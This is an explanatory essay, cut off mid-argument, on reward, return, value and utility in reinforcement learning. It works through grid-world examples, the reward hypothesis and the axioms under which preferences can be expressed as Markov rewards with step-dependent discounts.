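# Reward and Utility in Reinforcement Learning

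## Reward, return, value and utility

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Developers use it to make robots walk, master board games and train language models. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Its objective is to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less, so the best action is often not the one with the largest immediate reward. Many writers call that total "utility", but the word has two other meanings in the literature, and arguments about what rewards can express often depend on which meaning a writer has in mind.

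Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 at every step forever and a single immediate reward of 5. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the steady option is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, twice as much as the single reward, even though its first reward is smaller. Its running total first exceeds 5 at the seventh step. The ranking also depends on the multiplier, which textbooks call the discount factor and write as γ (gamma). A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the two options tie at γ = 0.8, and the steady one is worth only 2 at γ = 0.5.

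### From single steps to long-run totals

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), uses a can-collecting robot as an example of a reinforcement learning problem. The robot roams an office on a rechargeable battery. The agent is the software that makes the robot's high-level choices. The state is the battery's charge, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, and, when the charge is low, to go home and recharge. The reward is 1 for each can collected and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

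The example is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. They also treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when the hardware that performs it is inside the robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will, though the agent may know exactly how the reward is computed.

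The reward, r, belongs to a single state or step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a numerical stand-in for immediate worth and gives the cost of buying a solar panel as one example. The reward is negative on the day of the purchase, and the savings on electricity arrive as rewards on later days. Whether the panel was a good buy depends on the sum of these rewards. Similarly, the robot's trip home to recharge earns a reward of 0 but may still be the best thing to do.

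The return, G, is the discounted sum of the rewards along one trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Two runs of the same policy can have different returns, because chance affects where the agent ends up. The value of a state, V(s), averages over that chance. It is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[G], starting from s and following the policy

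A value therefore always belongs to a state and a policy together.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of university lecture notes, also interprets a γ of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the task ends at each step.

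Under any of these interpretations, γ affects which behaviour is best. One of Murphy's examples is a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle does equally well by stepping towards the reward or away from it, since it can always turn round later. With γ = 0.9, stepping towards the reward is worth more. With γ = 0, the agent gets no guidance until it is next to the reward. Murphy concludes that the choice of γ is up to the designer, like the choice of reward.

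### The Bellman equation and the advantage

The return has a convenient property: the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the expected reward on this step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. In the steady option above, the state never changes, so V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10 without summing an infinite series.

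Another of Sutton and Barto's examples, in which an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid, shows that a state's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, any move from square A earns 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge of the grid, where it tends to bump into the boundary and loses 1 each time. The landing square has a value of −1.3, so A is worth 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its reward. Any move from square B earns only 5 but leads to a square with a positive value, so B is worth 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

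For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the equation takes the best action in place of the average one:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the largest, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′))

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states.

Two further quantities compare actions. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between that and the value of the state:

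Advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in a given state. Its average over the policy's own choices in that state is zero. If the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage.

### The 4×3 grid world

The standard example comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 in the third edition (2010) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the bottom left corner, square (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second the row. A wall fills (2,2). The top right corner, (4,3), is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square below it, (4,2), is an exit with a reward of −1. Every other square has a reward of −0.04. The agent can try to move up, down,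 left or right. It goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays put. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

These are the values under the best policy:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | 0.705 (start) | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

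Nine squares share a single reward, −0.04, and their values run from 0.388 to 0.918. All the variation comes from what is likely to happen next. The best square, (3,3), is one step from the good exit, and the Bellman equation reproduces its value. The agent pays 0.04, reaches the exit with probability 0.8, bumps into the top wall with probability 0.1 and slips down to (3,2) with probability 0.1:

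−0.04 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.918 + 0.1 × 0.660 = 0.918

The bottom right corner has the lowest value of any square because, according to Gao, an agent trying to leave it may well slip into the −1 exit.

A program can find the whole table at once by setting every value to zero, then applying the equation to each square repeatedly until the values stop changing. Hahsler, in *MDP*, does this in code in 58 rounds. His values, which range from 0.428 to 0.958, are all 0.04 higher than the textbook's, but the best policy is the same. The values differ because he attaches the reward to moves instead of squares, so the last step into an exit carries no penalty.

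Hahsler also compares policies from the same starting square. His simple policy, "go up, then right along the top", averages 0.699 over a thousand simulated runs, compared with 0.737 for the best policy. A policy he drew at random scores −4, because the agent wanders until the simulation stops it after 100 moves.

His action values for the bottom right corner illustrate advantages. Moving left is best, at 0.428. Moving down, into the wall, has a value of 0.410, moving right 0.249, and moving up, into the bad exit, −0.700. Subtracting the best value from each gives advantages of 0, −0.018, −0.179 and −1.128. Under the textbook's convention, all four actions begin with the same reward of −0.04, so the reward on the present step does not show that moving up is much worse than the other actions.

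### Changing one number

The reward of −0.04 looks like a detail, a small charge for dawdling. Russell and Norvig vary it and find that the best policy changes with it:

| Reward per ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Make for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to +1, including the shortcut up from (3,1) that passes next to the bad exit |
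| −0.04 | From (3,1), turn back and go the long way round |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Run no risk of the bad exit at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

In the no-risk range, the agent at (3,2), beside the bad exit, keeps pushing left against the wall until a slip carries it up or down. This wastes many steps, but the penalty per step is tiny, and no slip from that move can end in the −1. At −0.04, the choice at (3,1) is closer than the table suggests. By Hahsler's figures, the long way round beats the shortcut by only 0.651 to 0.633.

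The best policy switches at sharp points because the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward per square, as AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7* notes in a hint. Without discounting, that value is the chance of leaving by the good exit, minus the chance of leaving by the bad one, plus the reward per square times the expected number of squares visited. A cautious policy is more likely to leave by the good exit but takes more steps, so its value is higher when the reward per square is only slightly negative and falls faster as that reward becomes more negative. If each policy's value is plotted as a line against the reward per square, the best policy is the one whose line is highest, and it changes where two lines cross.

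The last row of the table depends on the task being able to end. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value and leaves all rankings unchanged, a result that Sutton and Barto set as an exercise. If the reward at every step in the opening example were 2 higher, the two options would be worth 30 and 25 instead of 10 and 5. In the grid, the agent receives the constant only until it exits, so raising the reward per square from −0.04 to +0.01 makes the agent avoid the exit instead of seeking it.

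### Three meanings of "utility"

Russell and Norvig use "utility" for two of the quantities above. They call the return of a trajectory the utility of a history, and the value of a state its utility, U(s). They warn that U(s) and R(s) are "quite different quantities", since U(s) is long-term and R(s) is short-term. They give the starting square a utility of 0.705, which Sutton and Barto would call its value.

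The second meaning comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard form in the 1940s. A von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, so that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Suppose someone cares only about a prize of between $0 and $100, and we set the utility of $0 to 0 and of $100 to 1. If the person is indifferent between a certain $50 and a 70% chance of $100, then $50 has a utility of 0.7. The same person will prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100, which has an expected utility of only 0.5, even though both pay $50 on average. The person's preferences determine the relative spacing of the utilities, but the choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints is arbitrary. Such a function exists only if the preferences meet certain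 consistency conditions, called the vNM axioms.

That definition does not refer to steps. *Utilities and rationality*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Central Florida, illustrates the contrast with a university course: "homework and midterm grades are rewards, the final grade is utility". The slides list several ways to relate the two, the simplest of which is to define utility as the sum of the rewards. Murphy relies on this relation when he describes maximising the expected sum of rewards as an instance of maximising expected utility.

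The description is correct if the return is the trajectory's utility for the person concerned, which is a substantial condition. If one policy has a certain return of 10 and another has an even chance of 25 or 0, their values are 10 and 12.5, so a standard agent prefers the second. A designer who feels about returns as the person above feels about dollars may prefer the first. For that designer, the return is "utility" in Russell and Norvig's sense but not in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal is a sum of rewards, implies that other rewards would suit the designer better.

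In a third, looser sense, a system's utility function is whatever the system is trying to bring about. *Utilities and rationality* mixes this sense with the second. It first says that utilities "summarize the goals of the agent", then uses them to represent preferences between lotteries, and ends by asking what the utilities of an artificial general intelligence should be. For a trained system, "pursued goal" is a clearer term for what it actually steers towards.

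We have to observe an agent's behavior to tell what goal it pursues, because a finished agent need not contain any rewards or values. The solution to the grid world is a list of nine arrows, one per square, and a program can follow them without storing a single number. The arrows fit the goal "reach the +1 exit" and the goal "reach the top right corner" equally well. The two goals require different moves only if someone moves the exit.

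### Two conflations

One common mistake is to treat a judgement of long-run worth as a reward. People who score an agent while watching it tend to rate how promising its situation looks, which is an estimate of value. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that the rewards people give depend on the agent's whole policy and not just on its current state.

In the grid, suppose an expert scores each square by how good a position it is, gets every score right, and enters the scores as rewards. The scores are the values in the first table, and all nine are positive, even the 0.388 in the bottom right corner. With a positive reward on every ordinary square and no discounting, the best policy is never to leave. The expert's scores already include future reward, and the agent's sum counts it again at every step.

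The other mistake is to treat the reward as what the designer or the agent wants. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and builds a reward function to get a learner, Bob, to carry it out. They separate the question of what the task is from that of which signal conveys it, and treat reward as an answer to the second. The designer of the grid world wants the agent to leave by the good exit, fairly soon and without much risk. A reward of −0.04 per square happens to produce such a route, but the designer need not care about the lost 0.04 itself. Training the agent on that number selects a set of arrows, and what a more complex system pursues after such training is a separate question from what its designer rewarded.

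## The claim that every goal is a sum of rewards

In the grid world, a reward of −0.04 per square happened to produce the route its designer wanted. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, some suitable reward exists for every goal. Sutton proposed that people's "goals and purposes" can all be "well thought of as" maximising a single quantity, "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward.

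Sources differ on who proposed the idea. Taha attributes it to Sutton in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. Sutton and Barto write in their textbook's historical notes that Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, suggested it in a personal communication. Abel and colleagues, who include Littman, call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis".

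Littman discusses this claim in a guest lecture for an online course, which Bochman (2022) summarises in *Markov Decision Processes*. He adapts the proverb about fishing. Giving a man a fish is like traditional programming, and teaching him to fish is like supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of correct answers. Reinforcement learning is like giving him a need for fish and letting him figure out the rest. Littman also has doubts about the claim, suggesting that cumulative reward may fail to capture risk aversion or a liking for variety, and that good people do not usually pursue one goal single-mindedly.

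### What each phrase means

"Goals and purposes" is the least exact phrase in the claim. A goal could be an end state, a ranking of outcomes or a way of behaving, and much of the later argument depends on which meaning a writer chooses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories.

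Because the hypothesis is worded "well thought of as" rather than "is", it does not require anyone's brain to contain a reward signal. Sutton applied a similar standard to goals in general in a 2016 essay on the definition of intelligence. According to Matuschak's notes on that essay, a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system's behaviour in terms of a goal. Bowling and colleagues interpret the phrase more strictly. They require that, for any set of preferences, some reward function and discount function rank all policies in the same order as the preferences do, rather than only agree on the best policy.

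"Expected value" means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The hypothesis includes this averaging, so a designer who dislikes gambles has to build that dislike into the rewards.

The term "cumulative sum" doesn't specify whether to discount. Some tasks call for a plain total, others for a discounted sum or an average per step. Bowling and colleagues cover all of these by letting the discount factor vary from step to step and comparing policies by their expected running totals. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its expected total is always at least as high. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, while another earns nothing for five steps and 2 at every step after that. Without discounting, their totals are equal at step 10 and the second policy is ahead from then on, so it counts as better.

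"Scalar" means that the signal is a single number, so a designer who cares about both speed and safety must put them on one scale. "Received" can mean either that the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, as a robot might by counting the cans it collects, or that an outside observer supplies it, such as a person who scores the robot's manners. Bowling and colleagues treat the two cases separately.

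### The case for the hypothesis

Sutton and Barto give examples of varied tasks whose goals can be expressed as rewards. A robot learning to walk can get reward in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze can get −1 for every step before it escapes. A chess program can get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. These tasks have little in common, but all are instances of one mathematical problem, so an algorithm for that problem can work on any of them. In their teaching slides, Sutton and Barto are more cautious than the hypothesis. They ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

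John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if we accept both his definition and the reward hypothesis, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

Sums also make the problem easier to solve. Partway through a run, the rewards already collected are fixed, so the best way to continue does not depend on them. That is why the Bellman equation needs only one value per state. The grid world has nine ordinary squares and four moves, which gives 262,144 possible policies, but nine values are enough to identify the best one. If the goal were instead to finish with a total of exactly 10, the best next move would depend on the total so far, and one value per square would not be enough.

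Finally, the designer is free to choose the reward, so a critic can refute the hypothesis only by showing that no reward would work, and one badly chosen reward is not a counterexample. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and it shows no improvement. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. If the robot loses 1 per step instead, the returns are about −10 and −10,000, so faster escapes earn higher returns. Littman notes that this version can also cause trouble if the agent has a small chance of getting stuck and never reaching the goal.

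Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Knowledge of how to play should go elsewhere, such as in the program's initial policy or value estimates.

### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 Sutton made a different claim in *Reward is enough*, written with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Their thesis, which Sutton's lecture slides quote, is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". *Reward is enough* argues that in a rich enough environment, an agent needs such abilities to earn even a simple reward, so an agent that learns to maximise the reward will acquire them. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) lists the abilities, including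 perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation, and argues that reward maximisation does not explain them.

The reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as a reward, whereas "Reward is enough" claims that maximising a reward takes intelligence. Neither claim implies the other. Maximising a simple reward might produce every ability the paper lists even if some goals can't be expressed as a reward. A reward might also express a goal perfectly even if no known algorithm can learn to achieve that goal.

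Sutton clarified the paper's scope in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). The interviewer, Stephen Hanson, asked why the paper did not explain how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton answered that the paper was about the problem, not methods for solving it. He said that reward is enough to specify the problem, and that the problem then drives the agent to build a model. He added that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

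This defence makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative, since a definition cannot explain how people or machines acquire language. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat similarly calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless and says that the paper offers no specific evidence. The idea that simple rewards in rich environments produce many abilities is easier to test, and game-playing programs give it some support. As Sutton told Hanson, a Go program in training learns to judge both whether it is winning and which move to make. But Go has a clear reward and known rules. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that the field had yet to produce agents that learn a model of the world for themselves and then plan with it.

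Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to the use of a single number.

### Where the reward should come from

Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) is mainly about the practical question of where an agent's rewards should come from. They expect AI systems to learn less from human data and more from long streams of their own experience. In passages quoted in Antonelli's notes on the paper (2025), they say that rewards should come from what happens in the environment, not from "human prejudgement". They also complain that language-based AI mostly aims at outcomes within a short exchange, whereas people pursue goals such as better health or learning a new language. A single step towards such a goal may bring no immediate benefit, so its reward can be low even if it contributes to a high return over months or years.

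The paper proposes a high-level objective that represents what the user wants and a lower-level reward function that selects and combines measurable signals. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes how the agent would adjust its reward function as the user's goals change, adding some measurements and dropping others. An agent that helps a user get healthier might start with a daily step count, then drop it when the user injures a knee.

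The sum such an agent maximises would change from month to month. We can still reconcile this with the reward hypothesis by treating the user's long-run satisfaction as the real reward and the step count as a rough stand-in for it. But someone then has to define satisfaction at the upper level. A 2026 blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, criticises the paper for not explaining how the two levels would work together. For example, the paper does not specify which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how the agent would adapt its reward function without drifting from the user's intent.

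Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported in January. In September, Fortune (2026) described it as committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he again called having a goal a central part of intelligence.

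### When the claim is trivially true

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as one of the dogmas that have shaped the field. On one reading, no example could refute it. Suppose the goal is just to behave in a certain way, and the designer already has a policy that specifies an action for every state. Let the reward be +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, an agent that always follows the policy has a return of 10. An agent that departs from it once, on the first step, gets −1 + 9 = 8. Later departures reduce the return by less, but every departure reduces it, so the chosen policy is the best one. The same method works for a policy of walking in circles or doing nothing.

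This scheme needs a small change for tasks that end, because the agent can gain by prolonging the run. Suppose we apply it to the arrows of the 4×3 grid, with no discounting and no reward for the exits themselves. At (3,3), one step from the good exit, following the arrows gives an expected total reward of about 1.37. Stepping back once and then following them gives about 1.47, because the extra prescribed moves add more reward than the penalty takes away. A reward of 0 for prescribed actions and −1 for all others removes this incentive, since no run can then total more than 0.

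The construction is valid, but its reward only restates which action is right in each state. The designer must know those actions before writing down the reward, and finding them was supposed to be the agent's job. Bowling and colleagues raise this problem for any definition of goals in terms of behaviour. If the goal is a policy, the only computation left is to carry out the policy or express it in another form.

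The resulting reward also leaves out most of what made the policy good. In the bottom right corner of the grid, moving up into the bad exit is far worse than moving down into the wall, but both actions get a reward of −1 because every wrong action does. And if someone moves the good exit, the agent still earns its reward by following the arrows to the old corner, whereas a reward attached to the exit would move with it. Sutton and Barto's advice is meant to prevent rewards like this, which specify how to act but not what the actions should achieve.

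A related construction starts from a designer's preferences. If they meet the vNM axioms, every history has a utility, and Bowling and colleagues define each step's reward as the change in utility it brings. If the utility of the history so far goes from 0 to 4, then to 3, then to 7, the rewards are 4, −1 and 4, which add up to 7. This always works, but a step's reward can depend on everything that came before it. Computing it may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer does not have.

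A serious test of the hypothesis must therefore specify what counts as a goal, and what information the reward may use, before anyone looks for a reward. Abel and colleagues have an imaginary designer, Alice, first choose a task, which may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They then ask whether a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can convey that task to the learner. Bowling and colleagues also start with the goal, defining it without reference to the environment. A chess player, for example, can prefer winning to drawing before knowing who the opponent is, although the best way to play depends on the opponent. The agent still has to work out how to achieve such a goal, and whether a Markov reward can express it depends on the structure of the preferences.

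## Which preferences a sum of rewards can represent

If a goal is a set of preferences between histories, a reward function expresses that goal when adding up the rewards ranks histories, and gambles over histories, the way the designer does. Rewards can express only some preferences, and Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which. They give five conditions, or axioms. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, which guarantee a utility function. The fifth guarantees that this utility can be split into rewards that each depend only on the latest step.

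### The four vNM axioms

The axioms concern gambles. A ≽ B means a person considers gamble A at least as good as gamble B, and A ~ B means the person is indifferent between them. The gamble pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling and colleagues use an apple, a banana and chocolate as examples.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Between an apple and a banana, the person prefers one or is indifferent, but always has an answer |
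| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate prefers apples to chocolate |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for p between 0 and 1 | Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some weighted coin between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a certain banana |

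The vNM theorem states that preferences over gambles meet all four axioms exactly when there is a function u that assigns higher values to better gambles and assigns each gamble the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Any other function that does both has the form a·u + b, with a > 0, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof.

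We can give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two is as good as the banana. If that gamble gives the apple 60% of the time, the banana has a utility of 0.6. Independence then lets us replace the banana with that gamble inside any larger one. A gamble with even odds of an apple or a banana becomes an 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of chocolate, so its utility is 0.8. Every gamble reduces in this way to a chance of getting the apple.

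People's preferences do not always satisfy these axioms. Someone may have no ranking of justice against mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also found many cases in which people's choices are inconsistent. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is separate from behaving well in pursuit of it. This defends the theorem, but it does not help anyone who has to infer a goal from inconsistent choices. Goals with hard limits can also violate the independence and continuity axioms.

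### A reward that remembers everything

When the outcomes are histories, the four axioms already allow Bowling and colleagues' simplest construction, in which the reward for a step is the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. In the sum over a run, every term cancels except the utility of the whole history and that of the empty history, ε. If we set u(ε) to 0, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

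So the four vNM axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on the whole past. But the same step can then earn different rewards. Suppose one cup of coffee is worth 3 and two cups together are worth 4. The first cup earns 3 and the second earns 1, although the step is identical, so computing the reward requires a record of the first cup.

A discount can sometimes remove the need for memory. If each cup of coffee has a reward of 3 and multiplies the worth of whatever follows by ⅓, two cups are worth 3 + ⅓ × 3 = 4. But the same multiplier applies to anything else that follows a coffee. If a walk is worth 6 alone, and a coffee followed by a walk is worth 9 in total, the multiplier has to be 1, so no single multiplier fits both cases.

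### Temporal γ-indifference

To get a Markov reward, we need each step to have one fixed effect on the worth of everything after it. Let t·A be the gamble in which step t happens first and A follows. The requirement is that putting t in front multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor, γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues restate this without mentioning utility. Moving the negative terms across gives

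u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

If we divide by 1 + γ(t), the coefficients on each side add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. Each side is then the expected utility of a gamble, and the equation becomes a statement of indifference:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

This is the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It must hold for all gambles A and B and every step t, with each γ(t) between 0 and 1.

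In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin flips. One yields either t followed by A, or B alone. The other yields either t followed by B, or A alone. The step t happens half the time in both, so the only difference is whether it delays A or B. The person must be indifferent between the gambles, even if A is far better than B. When γ(t) is below 1, delaying the better outcome loses more value than delaying the worse one, and the gamble that delays the better outcome makes up for this with a higher chance of getting it.

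The formula for a Markov reward now follows in a few lines:

1. The vNM axioms supply a utility function u. Shift it so that u(ε) = 0.
2. Define r(t) = u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
3. In the fifth axiom, let A be any history h and let B be the empty history. Since t followed by nothing is just t, the axiom becomes [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·h) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] ε ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] t + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] h.
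4. Indifference means equal expected utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).
5. Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying the last line repeatedly to three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum in which the discount depends on the step. Conversely, if utility has this form, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h, and rearranging this gives the fifth axiom. A Markov reward with step-dependent discounts can therefore represent preferences if and only if they meet all five axioms, a result Bowling and colleagues call the Markov Reward Theorem.

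Suppose a designer assigns a utility of 2 to a history x and 1 to a history y, and these become 2.8 and 1.9 when the step t is put before each history. The difference between them falls from 1 to 0.9, so γ(t) = 0.9. The reward r(t) is then 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 1, or equally 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1. A third history z with a utility of 5 must therefore have a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 when t comes before it. If the designer assigns 5.2 instead, x and z give γ(t) = 0.8 while x and y give 0.9, so no Markov reward fits.

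The mismatch would affect the designer's choices. Before t, the designer is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of z and a 75% chance of y, because both have a utility of 2. After t, x is worth 2.8 and the gamble is worth 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 1.9 = 2.725, so the designer prefers x. An agent can reflect that change in its choices only if it remembers t. If z were worth 5.5 after t instead of 5.2, the gamble would also be worth 2.8 and the designer would remain indifferent.

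Habits can produce this kind of change. In an example from *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), consuming more today may raise the level of consumption a person is used to, so the same amount tomorrow brings a different utility. The paper derives a step-by-step formula for such preferences too, but the formula's treatment of time and risk depends on the history.

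### What the preferences determine

Under the fifth axiom, the designer has little freedom in choosing rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves the preferences they represent, but adding a constant to each reward changes those preferences, because the theorem covers histories of different lengths and the constant is added more times in a longer history. In the 4×3 grid, adding a constant made the agent avoid the exit.

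The designer's preferences also determine the discount γ, which textbooks often leave the designer to choose. If γ(t) is 1 for every step, the objective is the plain sum of rewards. A constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a γ(t) of 0 on the last step of a task means that later rewards don't count.

Bowling and colleagues also describe a procedure for extracting both numbers. The designer ranks every possible step alone and every step repeated twice, then finds the break-even gamble for each. In the example above, t alone is worth 1 and t twice is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the designer can calculate γ(t) from those two answers. (A step with a reward of exactly 0 must be paired with a different step, since repeating it gives 0 under any discount.) With ten possible steps there are ten billion histories of length ten, but 20 numbers determine the utility of them all. The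 procedure assumes that the axioms hold, and it yields 20 numbers even if the designer's preferences violate them.

### Why one fixed discount is too narrow

Researchers such as Martha White proposed step-dependent discounts for practical reasons. Pitis (2019) later asked, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, whether a rational agent must discount at one constant rate. His counterexample is an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. The table compares the utilities he assigns to several plans with the values from the best attempt to reproduce them using a constant γ of 0.9.

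| Plan | Utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The first five rows determine the rewards. One step along the middle path followed by the best plan is worth 70, and the best plan from there is worth 80, so the step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. The same calculation gives −3 for a step along the high path. An agent that never jumps collects these rewards forever, for a discounted total of −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high one. Pitis prefers the high path to the middle one by 50 points, but the discounted totals are in the opposite order. Changing the constant γ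 does not help, because the middle path is exactly 10 points ahead at any γ below 1.

Using a different discount on each path solves the problem. If each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. If each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, staying there forever is worth 0 and staying for only one step is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70, as required.

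Pitis also argues that rational preferences have to take this form. To the vNM axioms he mainly adds dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans for what follows an action the same way before and after taking it. People often violate this requirement. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on the hundredth day take the $100 instead of waiting a day for the $110. With a constant daily discount γ, this reversal can't occur, because the choice always depends on whether 110γ is more than 100.

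If preferences are dynamically consistent, the agent's utilities for its later plans before the action and its utilities after the action represent the same ranking of gambles. By the vNM theorem, they can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The multiplier is the discount for that action and the constant is its reward:

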